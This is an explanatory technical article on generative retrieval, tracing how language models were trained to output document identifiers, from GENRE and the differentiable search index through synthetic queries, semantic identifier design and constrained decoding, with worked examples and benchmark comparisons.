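# Generative retrieval and the separation of retrieving from answering

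## What generative retrieval is and what it was meant to replace

Generative retrieval is a way of searching a collection of documents in which a language model reads a query and writes the identifier of a relevant document, token by token. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word or a digit. An ordinary search engine looks the query up in an index, a data structure built from the documents. A generative retriever uses the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in place of that index. Its developers train the model on the collection beforehand so that the weights store the connections between queries and documents. The idea took its present form between 2020 and 2022 and has since reached industry. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) lists working systems for video recommendation, e-commerce search and advertising.

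### One query, three documents

Suppose someone types "Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings?" into a search box, and the whole collection consists of three short documents:

- 41: Sala Baker played the villain Sauron in the Lord of the Rings films.
- 47: "Bad Guy" is a song by Billie Eilish.
- 82: In many countries, married couples wear rings on the fourth finger.

The numbers are document identifiers, or docids, and the searcher wants document 41. A docid is any number, code or string that names one document in a collection.

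The inverted index is the oldest method still in wide use. It lists the documents that contain each word, so that "rings", for example, points to 41 and 82, and "bad" points to 47. Search engines commonly rank the documents with a formula called BM25, which adds up a weight for each query word that a document contains and gives rare words more weight. In the usual version, a word that occurs in n of N documents has the weight ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). "Lord", "bad" and "guy", each found in one document of three, therefore weigh 0.98, and "rings", found in two, weighs 0.47. Ignoring small words such as "the", the film document scores 1.45 and the song scores 1.96. BM25 also corrects for word frequency and document length, but here the correction only helps the song, which is shorter. The song therefore ranks first, and nothing in the index connects "bad guy" with "villain".

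The query comes from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), where it is used to argue for dense retrieval. In dense retrieval, one neural network turns each document into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 in their system) and another does the same to the query. A document's score is the dot product of the two vectors, and the system returns the documents with the highest scores. Training moves a question's vector towards that of a passage that answers it and away from those of other passages, so "bad guy" and "villain" can end up close together though they share no words. Karpukhin and colleagues tested this on 21 million Wikipedia passages. For questions that people had typed into Google, the first 20 results contained the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on one of the five datasets, SQuAD,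 where the question writers could see the passage and reused its words.

Dense retrieval still needs an index, though the index no longer contains words. The system must store a vector for every passage and search through these vectors at each query.

A generative retriever reads the question and writes "4", then "1". At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole identifier is the product of these. In the notation of *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026), slightly simplified, an identifier z with L tokens has, for a query q, the probability

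$$P(z \mid q) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} P(z_\ell \mid q, z_{<\ell})$$

where $z_{<\ell}$ stands for the tokens already written. Say the model gives "4" a probability of 0.9 as the first digit and then gives "1" a probability of 0.8. Document 41 gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If "7" after "4" has a probability of 0.1, the song gets 0.09. Sorting the documents by these products produces a ranked list, just as sorting by BM25 scores or dot products does.

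*Computed, not Memorized* (2026) divides what the model must learn into two steps. An indexing step binds each document to its docid, and a retrieval step maps queries to the docids of relevant documents. Most systems also keep a list of valid docids so that the model cannot generate an identifier that belongs to no document.

The model's final output is the identifier "41", not a sentence about Sauron. *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval* (2026) describes the last step as a lookup in the collection that turns the identifier back into a document, which supplies the text the searcher reads.

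### From a document to an answer

With each of these methods somebody still has to read the document. Retrieval-augmented generation hands the reading to a second model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a dense retriever to a language model with 400 million parameters (a parameter is one weight). The retriever fetches a handful of passages, the system attaches each passage to the question, and the language model writes an answer. For a question x and a possible answer y, one version of their system computes

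$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

with the sum running over the retrieved passages z. In words: take the probability of the answer given each passage, weight it by how strongly the retriever favours that passage, and add up. Knowledge sits in two places here, in the language model's weights and in the store of passages, and Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update what the system knew by swapping the store.

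This is open-book answering, in which the model is given retrieved text along with the question. In closed-book answering, the model is given only the question and must answer from its weights. The term "closed-book" goes back to Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who compared the task in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* to an exam for which the student has to memorise everything beforehand. They trained several sizes of the language model T5 on questions and answers without any documents. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA test, the score rose from 29.1 with 220 million parameters to 50.1 with 11 billion, and to 60.5 after extra training in which the model filled in names and dates removed from Wikipedia text.

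The advantage of an open-book model depends on the questions. Lewis and colleagues' model matched the answer exactly on 44.5% of the Google questions, against 36.6% for the best closed-book T5, a far larger model. On WebQuestions, the difference was less than a percentage point. The advantage can also depend on model size. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that all the models in a family of small language models gained a lot when given a passage with the answer, but that the relative gain shrank on average as the models grew.

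Roberts and colleagues acknowledged some drawbacks that the scores don't measure. A closed-book model does not show where an answer came from, and when its confidence is low it produces a plausible but false answer. Training does not guarantee that the model has learned any particular fact, and its developers have no direct way to correct or delete one.

Generative retrieval combines closed-book question answering with document retrieval. The model works from its weights alone, but it outputs the identifier of a relevant document instead of an answer.

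### How researchers score retrieval

Three measures recur in this literature, and all of them evaluate only the ranked list of documents, not an answer.

- Hits@k is the share of queries for which a correct document appears among the first k results. BM25 put document 41 in second place, so the query about the bad guy counts as a miss for Hits@1 and as a success for Hits@10.
- Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the first k results, averaged over queries. If a query has four relevant documents and the first ten results include three of them, its Recall@10 is 0.75. When every query has exactly one relevant document, Recall@k and Hits@k are the same number.
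- MRR@10, short for mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, and counts zero if none is in the first ten. Two queries with their first relevant documents at ranks 2 and 12 give (1/2 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

### GENRE: writing the title of the page

The forerunner of today's systems used identifiers that people had already written: the unique titles of Wikipedia articles. In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to write the title of the right article, and called the system GENRE, for generative entity retrieval. Given a question, or a sentence with one name marked in it, the model scores titles with the same product of token probabilities as above. It keeps about ten promising beginnings at each step and extends only those, rather than computing the product for all six million titles. Query time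 therefore depends on the length of the titles (six tokens on average) and hardly at all on their number.

De Cao and colleagues criticized dense retrieval for several reasons. A dot product compares a finished summary of the query with a finished summary of the document, so it can miss a detail in the query that matters for that particular document. In GENRE, every token of the title depends directly on every word of the query. Dense retrieval also needs a sample of wrong documents to train against, and results can depend on choosing that sample well. GENRE needs no such sample because every token other than the right one already counts as wrong at each step. Dense retrieval also has to store document vectors, which take up space.

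De Cao and colleagues tested GENRE's document retrieval on KILT, a benchmark of 11 datasets that all draw on the same copy of Wikipedia. They measured R-precision, the share of relevant pages among the first R results, where R is the number of relevant pages for the query. GENRE averaged 69.7, compared with 56.0 for the best earlier system. The comparison somewhat favors GENRE, which was trained on the KILT data when some of the other systems were not, though De Cao and colleagues report that it still beat two of those systems when trained only on the data they had used. On the Google questions, the dataset closest to ordinary search, GENRE scored 60.3 and a dense system scored 60.7.

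GENRE took up 2.1 gigabytes of disk space, while the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues took up 70.9. Part of that gap comes from the size of the units retrieved, since the dense retriever stores a vector for each of 21 million passages and GENRE only names whole articles. But De Cao and colleagues estimated that one vector per article would still take up about 24 gigabytes.

In a smaller experiment, the one that matters most for what followed, De Cao and colleagues trained a second version of GENRE to write arbitrary numbers instead of titles. They tested both versions on finding the article that a marked name refers to, and the score fell from 88.8 with titles to 68.5 with numbers. So much of GENRE's performance came from the titles, which often repeat or resemble words in the input. But when the name in the text and the title had nothing in common, the scores were much closer,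 at 59.9 and 55.0. De Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was good at memorising and recalling identifiers even when they were numbers.

Using titles also makes it easy to add an article, since one just adds its title to the list of valid titles. In a test on 50 Wikipedia articles created after the training data ended, GENRE found all 19 whose title exactly matched the name in the text, and 14 of the other 31. It could do this because it relied on titles and used no description of the articles. This procedure therefore did not teach the model what an article says.

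### The proposal to do away with the index

A few months later, four researchers at Google called for much more in *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021). They began with the complaint that people with a question would like to ask an expert, but search engines give them a list of documents to read. Language models do write answers, but Metzler and colleagues called them dilettantes because they make things up and cannot justify what they write by pointing to the documents they learned it from. The researchers attributed these failings to the models learning which words go together but not which words belong to which document.

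Their remedy was a "corpus model", which would learn the relations among words, between words and documents, and among documents. Its inputs and outputs could be words or docids, so the same model could return docids for a query, an answer to a question, or, given a docid, a summary of that document or the docids of related ones. Training the model would replace building the index, and running it would replace retrieval and ranking.

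"Rethinking Search" uses the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns links and snippets, while a language model of the time returned a fluent paragraph with no indication of how far to trust it. The paper proposes a system that would return a paragraph setting out the evidence on both sides, with references to its sources. It describes two ways to build one. The easier way is to add a separate citation step to an ordinary language model, but because the writing and citing happen separately, the references may not fit the text. The other way is to train a single model that switches between generating words and document identifiers (docids), which the paper describes as harder but likely to work better.

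*Rethinking Search* is a research proposal and contains no experiments. It lists many unsolved problems, most of which are still relevant. If each document gets its own output token, the model grows with the collection. New documents have to be added to the weights without erasing old ones. The hardest problem is removing everything the model learned from a document when that document leaves the collection for legal or privacy reasons.

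The proposal has two separable parts: replacing the index with a model's weights, and using the same weights to produce an answer and cite its sources. The systems that followed mostly built the first part, beginning with the differentiable search index, a single model that maps queries to docids. *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2022) presents this model as a step towards the vision in *Rethinking Search*, and three of the four people behind that earlier paper worked on it. It also distinguishes the task from closed-book answering, since the model returns docids rather than answers.

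How well can a model's weights replace a search index, especially when the collection is large and keeps changing? Can the same model also supply the documents' content, or must a second step fetch and read the text?

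## Training a language model to act as the index

The differentiable search index (DSI), which Tay and colleagues presented in 2022, is a Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. It is called "differentiable" because training can measure the error in its output and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error, which is impossible with a list of words and document numbers. Tay and colleagues started from T5, the language model that Roberts and colleagues had used for closed-book answering, using four sizes from about 250 million to 11 billion parameters.

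### Indexing examples and retrieval examples

The training data are pairs of an input text and a docid. In an indexing example, the input is the document's own text. In a retrieval example, it is a question that the document answers. For the film document in the three-document collection above, the pairs would look like this:

| Kind of example | Input | Output to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Sala Baker played the villain Sauron in the Lord of the Rings films. | 41 |
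| Retrieval | Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings? | 41 |

Let D be the collection, Q the set of questions paired with a relevant document, and $z_d$ the docid of document d. Leaving aside how often each kind of example comes up, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{d \in D} \log P(z_d \mid d) \;-\; \sum_{(q,d) \in Q} \log P(z_d \mid q)$$

As before, a docid's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If the model gives docid 41 a probability of 0.72 for the question about the bad guy, that question adds −ln 0.72, or 0.33, to the sum. At a probability of 0.09 it would add 2.41, so correcting it would reduce the sum more. During training the model always receives the correct earlier digits, so it is trained to write "1" after "4" even when it would have got the "4" wrong.

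Retrieval examples are expensive because people have to ask questions and match them to documents. Indexing examples need only the document, so every document can have one. Training on them also links each docid to its document's content. GENRE could use the words in a title, but the number 41 has no inherent connection to films or villains.

Tay and colleagues tried three kinds of docid: an arbitrary number written digit by digit, a single new token for each document, and a semantic identifier, which shares its first digits with the identifiers of similar documents.

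### Training on both at once

Tay and colleagues found that mixing indexing and retrieval examples from the start of training worked much better than teaching the model to index first and retrieve afterwards, which gave mediocre results. In the mixed training, a prompt in each input marked which task the example belonged to. About 32 indexing examples for every retrieval example generally worked well, and ratios far from that generally did badly.

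The model processed 128 examples before each update of its weights. At a ratio of 32 to 1, about 124 of them are documents and four are questions. If it drew documents evenly, a full run of a million updates would go through each of the 228,000 documents in the largest test collection more than 500 times, whereas building an inverted index takes one pass.

The model must learn which docid belongs to which document before it can retrieve anything, so retrieval depends on indexing but not the reverse. Tay and colleagues point out that this differs from the usual case, where a model is trained on two tasks because each helps with the other.

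### What happened when they changed the recipe

Tay and colleagues tested which parts of the training mattered by varying how the model learned the documents while keeping the task of answering queries with docids. They used the NQ100K dataset, with arbitrary numbers as docids.

| How the model learned the documents | Hits@1 |
|---|---|
| No indexing examples | 0% |
| Read the text, write the docid | 13.5% |
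| Both directions | 13.2% |
| Read the docid, write the text | 0% |
| Fill in gaps in a string of docid and text | 0% |

Docid-to-text training failed, even though a model that learned perfectly to write a document from its number would contain the whole document. Search needs the reverse association, from text to number. Text-to-docid training practises that association, but the model never practises writing any of a document's content, which is a limitation when someone wants an answer from it.

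Tay and colleagues also varied how much of the document the model read. Scores fell substantially when the input went beyond 64 tokens, and the main experiments used only the first 32. Removing repeated and uninformative words didn't help. Using a random stretch of the document instead of its opening didn't help either, which they attributed to the difficulty of associating one docid with many different texts.

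The abstract describes a model whose parameters encode "all information about the corpus", but the main experiments trained the model on roughly the first sentence or two of each Wikipedia article.

### The results of 2022

Tay and colleagues took their test questions from Natural Questions, which the earlier studies also used. The dataset pairs each Google question with a Wikipedia article that answers it. They made three sets from it, each named for its approximate number of question-document pairs. NQ10K has about 10,000 documents, NQ100K has 86,000 and NQ320K has 228,000. They compared their model with BM25 and with a dense retriever, or dual encoder, that also started from T5.

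These are the scores from the paper's results table, with the 11-billion-parameter version of each neural system:

| System | NQ10K, Hits@1 | NQ100K, Hits@1 | NQ320K, Hits@1 | NQ320K, Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 12.4 | 20.9 | 11.6 | 34.4 |
| Dense retriever | 22.1 | 24.1 | 24.3 | 67.3 |
| DSI, one token per document | 39.4 | 25.3 | 24.0 | 55.1 |
| DSI, arbitrary numbers | 46.7 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 55.9 |
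| DSI, semantic identifiers | 48.5 | 26.9 | 40.4 | 70.3 |

(The introduction to the paper gives the smallest dense retriever 12.4% on NQ10K. In the table that is BM25's score, and the dense retriever has 16.2%.)

DSI's headline result on NQ320K was a Hits@1 of 40.4%, against 24.3% for the dense retriever. Its lead shrank to three points at Hits@10, where the correct document only had to appear among the first ten. Both leads depended on semantic identifiers. With the other two kinds of identifier, DSI only matched the dense retriever at Hits@1 and fell well behind it at Hits@10.

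DSI could also retrieve documents without training on any retrieval examples. Trained only on indexing examples, with one token per document, the largest model reached 25.1% on NQ320K. BM25 scored 11.6%, and Sentence-T5, a dense model not trained on these questions, scored 16.9%.

The paper's appendix considerably weakens the headline result. Tay and colleagues put the documents for the test questions at the end of the indexing data and shuffled the data only within a moving window of 5,000 examples. The model therefore trained on the test documents in a burst, partly forgot them while training on the others, and learned them again on the next pass, so its score rose and fell. The researchers saved copies of the model during training and reported the one that scored best on those same test questions, which in effect meant one that had just trained on the test documents.

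For the 11-billion-parameter model with semantic identifiers, Hits@1 was 40.4% at the peak and 12.2% at the trough. Tay and colleagues take the average, 26.3%, to represent a run with the test documents spread evenly through the data. They observe that DSI still beats the dense retriever on average. At Hits@1 this is true of the three larger models, by two points or less, but not of the smallest, which averaged 19.7% against the dense retriever's 20.5%. At Hits@10 it isn't true of any model. The largest DSI model averaged 50.2%, while the dense retriever scored 67.3%.

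The evidence that DSI outperforms dense retrieval was weak from the start. A proof of concept does not have to outperform existing methods, though, and a model that names the right article out of 228,000 for a quarter of questions has clearly learned something.

### Why documents make poor practice for questions

According to the appendix, the 11-billion-parameter model with semantic identifiers wrote the right docid 92.0% of the time when given a document's opening, but at most 40.4% of the time when given a question. The model had stored most of the docids but often could not produce the right one from a question.

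Two teams proposed an explanation and a remedy within months: Zhuang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Indexing and Retrieval for Differentiable Search Index*, and Wang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Corpus Indexer for Document Retrieval*. A later paper from Google and the University of Waterloo separates the problem into two gaps, one of text style and one of coverage. This was the work of Pradeep, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Generative Retrieval Scale to Millions of Passages?*

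Queries and documents differ in style, since queries are short and ask for something, while documents are long and state things. Zhuang and colleagues counted 7,478 tokens in the average NQ320K document and 12 in the average test question. The difference in length was smaller when Tay and colleagues ran DSI, because they cut each document off at 32 tokens. But 32 tokens are less than half a percent of an average article, so when a question concerns something further down, the indexing example contains nothing that connects the question to the article.

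Every document has an indexing example, but only some have a training question. In the full MS MARCO collection, a common benchmark with 8.8 million passages, 5.8% of passages have one. For the rest, the model trains only on the passage's text and then has to respond to questions.

Both teams filled the gaps with synthetic queries, which are questions that another language model writes for a given document. Zhuang and colleagues called their version DSI-QG, for query generation. On NQ320K it works as follows:

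1. A T5 model that has learned to turn documents into questions writes 100 questions for each document. At each step it picks at random among the ten most likely next tokens, since always choosing the most likely wording would produce less varied questions.
2. A second model reads each question together with the document and scores how well they match. The 50 best questions stay.
3. The DSI model trains on these questions, each paired with the document's docid. The document's text drops out of the training data altogether.

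### One document, from text to training pairs

Zhuang and colleagues give an example from XOR QA, a dataset with English documents and questions in seven other languages. The document is a short biography of Ryusaku Yanagimoto, a Japanese naval officer who commanded the aircraft carrier Sōryū, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor and went down with his ship at the Battle of Midway. Suppose its docid is 58213.

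The original DSI would make one indexing example from the document, with the input "On 6 October 1941, Yanagimoto was given command of the aircraft carrier…" and the document's identifier, 58213, as the output. It would add a retrieval example only if the training set contained a question about Yanagimoto.

For DSI-QG, the question writer produced 100 questions in Russian alone. The table paraphrases the three the scoring model ranked highest and the three it ranked lowest.

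| Rank | Question, in English | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When did Captain Yanagimoto die? | Training pair with 58213 |
| 2 | Which ship did Yanagimoto serve on first? | Training pair with 58213 |
| 3 | Which war did Yanagimoto fight in? | Training pair with 58213 |
| 98 | How many ships were on Yanagimoto's yacht? | Discarded |
| 99 | Where was the Sōryū in April 2019? | Discarded |
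| 100 | For how many years did the Sōryū rule? | Discarded |

The system kept ten questions in each of the seven languages, so this one biography turned into 70 training pairs.

The dataset matches this document with a Russian question asking for the name of the Sōryū's first captain. None of the top three questions asks this, and the biography mentions that Yanagimoto commanded the ship but not that he was the first to do so. To output 58213 for that question, the model has to generalise from questions about the same man and ship.

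The DSI model is never trained on the text of the biography, so Yanagimoto's death at Midway can reach its weights only through a question that mentions it. From that question, the model learns only which document to return. *Understanding Differential Search Index for Text Retrieval* (2023), which uses DSI-QG as its test case, lists storing a document's key information as completely as possible among the requirements for an index. Its tests pointed to weaknesses in the basic abilities of DSI models. With synthetic queries, completeness depends on which questions the query-generating model produces.

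### How much synthetic queries helped

On NQ320K, DSI-QG reached 63.5% Hits@1 with a model of about 200 million parameters, compared with 27.4% for the original DSI. Model size now mattered much less, as a model four times as large reached only 65.1%.

On XOR QA, where the questions and documents are in different languages, the small and large versions of the original DSI averaged only 0.3% and 1.5% Hits@1. DSI-QG averaged 39.2% and 41.9%, and a multilingual dense retriever averaged 26.7%. This is good evidence for the style gap, because a Korean question shares almost no words with an English indexing example. The synthetic queries in DSI-QG let the model train on Korean questions.

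On NQ320K, DSI-QG's accuracy rose steeply as the number of questions per document increased from one to five. With five, DSI-QG was already more accurate than the original DSI. Using 50 or more questions brought no significant gain over using five to 20.

The Neural Corpus Indexer of Wang and colleagues kept the document's text and added questions to it. Each document came with its first 64 words, ten random stretches of 64 words and 15 synthetic queries, all paired with the same semantic identifier. Wang and colleagues also changed the part of the network that writes the docid so that it could treat the same digit differently depending on its position and on the digits before it. The small version scored 65.9% Recall@1 on NQ320K, which is equivalent to Hits@1 here. They then removed one component at a time:

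| Version of the Neural Corpus Indexer | Recall@1 on NQ320K |
|---|---|
| Complete | 65.9 |
| Without synthetic queries | 60.2 |
| Without document text as input | 62.5 |
| With random docids instead of semantic ones | 62.8 |
| Without the changed docid writer | 63.4 |

Removing the synthetic queries hurt results the most. Pradeep and colleagues rebuilt several of these systems under the same conditions and also found that synthetic queries helped far more than anything else they tried. The changes to the network did not reliably improve results further. They also got slightly better results from random stretches of a document than from its opening, which contradicts the earlier finding of Tay and colleagues.

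The synthetic questions used for training should resemble those that people will ask. Wang and colleagues gained three points by training their question generator on Natural Questions rather than using one trained on other data. In a sample of 100,000 MS MARCO passages, Pradeep and colleagues measured how many words each test question shared with the closest synthetic question for the right passage. The model did better when the two shared more words, but it still performed well when they shared few, so it does more than match a new question with one seen in training.

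Findings conflict on whether to discard low-scoring questions. On XOR QA, Zhuang and colleagues got better results from the ten best-scoring questions per language than from ten random ones. On the MS MARCO sample, Pradeep and colleagues got worse results from the best-scoring questions than from the same number chosen at random, and keeping all 100 worked best. The data may explain the difference. The model that generated questions for XOR QA was trained on only about 15,000 pairs and had to work in seven languages, so it probably produced more nonsensical questions. When most questions are sound, filtering mainly reduces their variety.

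### One benchmark, several collections

Nicolas, Randrianarivo and colleagues reported in *REDSI* (September 2026) that DSI had become the standard baseline for generative retrieval even though other researchers found it hard to reproduce. No public implementation covered all three kinds of docid, and the DSI scores reported in papers varied widely. NQ320K contributed to the problem because research groups had each prepared it from Natural Questions in their own way, often without reporting all the details.

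The 2022 papers used different collections under the name "NQ320K". BM25 does not learn from training questions, so its score should be about the same wherever the collection is the same. Its Hits@1 was 11.6% for Tay and colleagues, 15.1% for Wang and colleagues and 29.3% for Zhuang and colleagues. Different BM25 software and settings may account for some of this, but the collections also differed in size. Tay and colleagues counted 228,000 unique documents, while Pradeep and colleagues counted 109,000 in the version of Wang and colleagues. Pradeep and colleagues renamed that version NQ100k to reflect its size, but Tay and colleagues had already used the name for something else. Part of the difference in size may come from the handling of duplicates. Tay and colleagues compared the first 4,000 characters of each page, so two versions of the same article counted as two documents if their openings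 differed.

The choice of which version of a collection to use can reverse a finding. Tay and colleagues reported 0% Hits@1 without indexing examples and concluded that docids mean nothing to a model that hasn't seen such examples. Pradeep and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Wang and colleagues' collection, using a small T5 and only the human questions, and got between 49% and 51%.

Most of the discrepancy probably comes from how many documents have a training question. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 98.4% do, so the model can learn nearly every docid from questions alone. Tay and colleagues' NQ100K has 100,000 questions spread over 86,000 documents. With only 14,000 more questions than documents, at most 28,000 questions can share their document with another question. Tay and colleagues picked the test questions at random, so for at least 70% or so of them, the correct document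 had no training question.

The MS MARCO sample fits this explanation. About 93% of its passages have a training question, and the 7% without one are about as numerous as the roughly 7,000 passages that Pradeep and colleagues included for the test questions. Without indexing examples, no model scored above 1.1 in MRR@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. The original DSI recipe, with arbitrary numbers as docids, scored 23.9. Adding synthetic queries raised the score to 77.7, and training on synthetic queries alone gave 78.7.

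Indexing examples are therefore essential for documents that nobody has asked about and much less important for the rest. The benefit of synthetic queries also depends on whether documents already have human questions. Zhuang and colleagues reported a gain of 36 points over DSI on NQ320K. They say they implemented DSI themselves, but their DSI scores for NQ320K are identical to those of Tay and colleagues, while BM25 scored two and a half times as high in their paper as in Tay and colleagues' paper. Some of the 36 points may therefore come from an easier collection. In Wang and colleagues' collection, where nearly every document already had a human question, synthetic queries added about six points in their experiments and about eight in those of Pradeep and colleagues.

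Nicolas and colleagues released an implementation with all three kinds of docid and a documented procedure for building NQ320K. Their results are "competitive with or stronger than" earlier DSI baselines, so the method still works when others reimplement it, but rankings that compare scores from different papers are less reliable. *Computed, not Memorized*, from October 2026, still uses NQ320K, but divides the documents into a group for initial training and a group that the model has not seen, and discards any question with correct documents in both. This creates yet another version of the collection, though the paper also tests some of the competing docids in the same DSI architecture, so those systems differ only in their identifiers.

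## Document identifiers and how they are generated

DSI's results on NQ320K depended heavily on the kind of docid. The choice affects what the model has to learn. It also affects how the model searches, because a model that generates a docid one token at a time has to choose the first token before the rest.

### Kinds of identifier

The film document from the three-document collection could have any of these identifiers:

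| Kind | Possible identifier | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic token | One new token, reserved for this document | The model writes it in a single step | The output layer grows with the collection |
| Arbitrary number | 4, 1 | Ten digits are enough for any collection | The digits have nothing to do with the content |
| Semantic identifier | 1, 2 | Similar documents share their first codes | Two documents can end up with the same codes |
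| Title or URL | Sala Baker | The model already knows the words | No other document may have the same title |
| N-gram | villain Sauron | Any piece of the text will do | Other documents may contain the same words |
| Pseudo-query | Who played Sauron? | It resembles what people type | Another model has to write it first |

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A pseudo-query is a question like the synthetic queries in DSI-QG, except that the model generates it instead of taking it as input.

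Atomic tokens avoid the problems of generating an identifier piece by piece. Each token has its own row of weights in the model's output layer, so the method resembles dense retrieval, which uses one vector per document.

If documents are numbered arbitrarily, 41 and 47 share a first digit but may have nothing else in common. To generate the "4", the model has to learn that it stands for a film, a song and every other document numbered in the forties. Semantic identifiers are meant to make this first step easier. DSI and the Neural Corpus Indexer build them by hierarchical clustering. They turn each document into a vector, sort the vectors into, say, ten groups of neighbours, and keep splitting each group until the groups are small. A document's identifier lists the numbers of the groups it belongs to, from largest to smallest.

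### Building an identifier from two codes

Most newer systems use quantisation, which replaces a vector with the closest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. In residual quantisation, the first code gives a rough position and each further code corrects the error that remains. If $z^0$ is the document's vector and $v_u^l$ is entry u of codebook l, then the code at position l and the remaining error are

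$$y^l = \arg\min_u \lVert z^{l-1} - v_u^l \rVert, \qquad z^l = z^{l-1} - v_{y^l}^l$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the procedure. Let the film document have the vector (5, 2), and let there be two codebooks with three entries each:

| Code | First codebook | Second codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 4) | (1, 0.5) |
| 3 | (−3, −2) | (0, −1) |

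1. The distances from (5, 2) to the entries of the first codebook are 1.4, 6.3 and 8.9. The first code is 1.
2. Subtracting (4, 1) from (5, 2) leaves (1, 1).
3. The distances from (1, 1) to the entries of the second codebook are 2.2, 0.5 and 2.2. The second code is 2.

The film document's identifier is therefore 1, 2. A document about another film, at (3, 1), would get 1, 1, sharing the first code. If the song document is at (−1, 5), it gets 2, 2. Its second code matches the film document's, but this is only weak evidence that the two documents are similar, because each second code only describes a correction to the first.

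Product quantisation instead cuts the vector into parts, here 5 and 2, and looks up each part in a separate codebook. No code depends on an earlier one, so the first code is no more important than the last.

### Which semantic identifiers work

In *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval* (October 2026), Allal, Randrianarivo and Lamprier trained a small T5 on dozens of identifier designs for each of two collections, about 320,000 MS MARCO documents and about 110,000 Wikipedia articles. The designs included product quantisation, residual quantisation and hybrids that split the vector into parts and apply residual quantisation to each. The researchers built some codebooks one position at a time with k-means, a clustering method, and built others through training that adjusted all the codebooks together.

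The most important factor was whether each document had its own identifier. Allal and colleagues measure this with the uniqueness ratio, the number of different identifiers divided by the number of documents. If 100 documents share 90 identifiers, the ratio is 0.9. Retrieval scores collapsed when the ratio was below about 0.9. Among designs with higher ratios, MRR@10 differed by at most 4.0 points on MS MARCO and 4.3 on the Wikipedia articles. A hybrid design had the best MS MARCO score, 46.3. Changing the codebook size between 128 and 512 entries changed scores by about a point.

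Design mattered more when identifiers had to be short. With four codes per document, residual quantisation with jointly trained codebooks had a uniqueness ratio of 0.95 and scored 44.0 on MS MARCO. With k-means codebooks, the ratio fell to 0.53. Using 256 codes in each of four positions allows 4.3 billion identifiers, but k-means concentrated the documents in a few of them. Product quantisation needed 16 codes per document to do well, and its score fell to 38.7 with 12.

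Not every set of unique identifiers will do. Every design in the study started from vectors that represent the documents' content. DSI did much worse with arbitrary numbers, which are also unique. Uniqueness looks like a minimum requirement, and none of the other measures that Allal and colleagues tried explained much of the variation among the designs that met it.

### Learning the identifiers together with retrieval

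All these designs fix the identifiers before the retriever's training starts. If two products have the same codes but shoppers search for them with different queries, the retriever can't give them different codes. Adjusting the codes during training is difficult because each one is chosen by finding the closest codebook entry. A slight change to a document's vector usually doesn't change which entry is closest, so there is no gradient to show which way to move the vector.

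Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Geometric Indexing for End-to-End Generative Retrieval*, replace the choice with a weighted average during training. At position j, code k gets the weight

$$p_{j,k} = \frac{\exp((s_{j,k} + g_{j,k})/\tau)}{\sum_{l} \exp((s_{j,l} + g_{j,l})/\tau)}$$

where s is the similarity between the vector and the codebook entry, g is random noise and τ is a "temperature". Suppose the three first codes in the example above get the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The system then passes on 0.7 × (4, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 4) + 0.1 × (−3, −2) = (2.3, 1.3) instead of (4, 1). Since every weight affects this result, an error in retrieval can adjust all of them, and through them the document's vector. The temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.1 in the course of training. This pushes the largest weight towards 1, so the average comes to resemble the single choice that the finished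 system makes.

The design, called DGI, also uses the same codebooks to assign codes and to score them when the model writes them. It compares vectors by their angle (cosine similarity) instead of by dot product, because training tends to make the vectors of popular items longer, which gives them high dot products even with queries they match poorly.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested DGI on a log of web searches and on one from an online shop. On the web log, its Hits@1 was 50.5%, compared with 43.2% for a system with fixed identifiers and 46.6% for the dense model Sentence-T5. On the shop's log, DGI's Hits@1 was 2.2%, about the same as Sentence-T5's, but its Hits@10 was higher, at 13.2% compared with 11.6%.

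It is less clear how much of this comes from learning the identifiers jointly. The paper's table of experiments with parts removed lists the full model at 56.5% on the web log, not 50.5%, and the shop figures don't match either, so only comparisons within that table are safe. In that table, going back to dot products lowered Hits@1 on the web log by 18.8 points, while removing the weighted average and the shared codebooks together lowered it by only 4.6. On the shop's log, removing the joint learning had the larger effect, lowering Hits@10 from 9.2% to 4.3%, while going back to dot products lowered it to 6.5%.

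DGI also stores a vector for every item and uses it to rank items that have the same codes. In a seven-day test on a large e-commerce platform, Wang, Zhao and colleagues added DGI to the existing search system without replacing its ordinary index, and the share of results that people clicked on rose by 1.27%.

### Keeping the model to valid identifiers

Constrained decoding limits a model to generating valid docids, which most systems store in a prefix tree. The tree starts with one branch for each valid first token, and each branch divides according to the tokens that can follow. For the docids 41, 47 and 82, with each digit as a token, the first branches are 4 and 8. Branch 4 leads to 1 and 7, and branch 8 leads only to 2.

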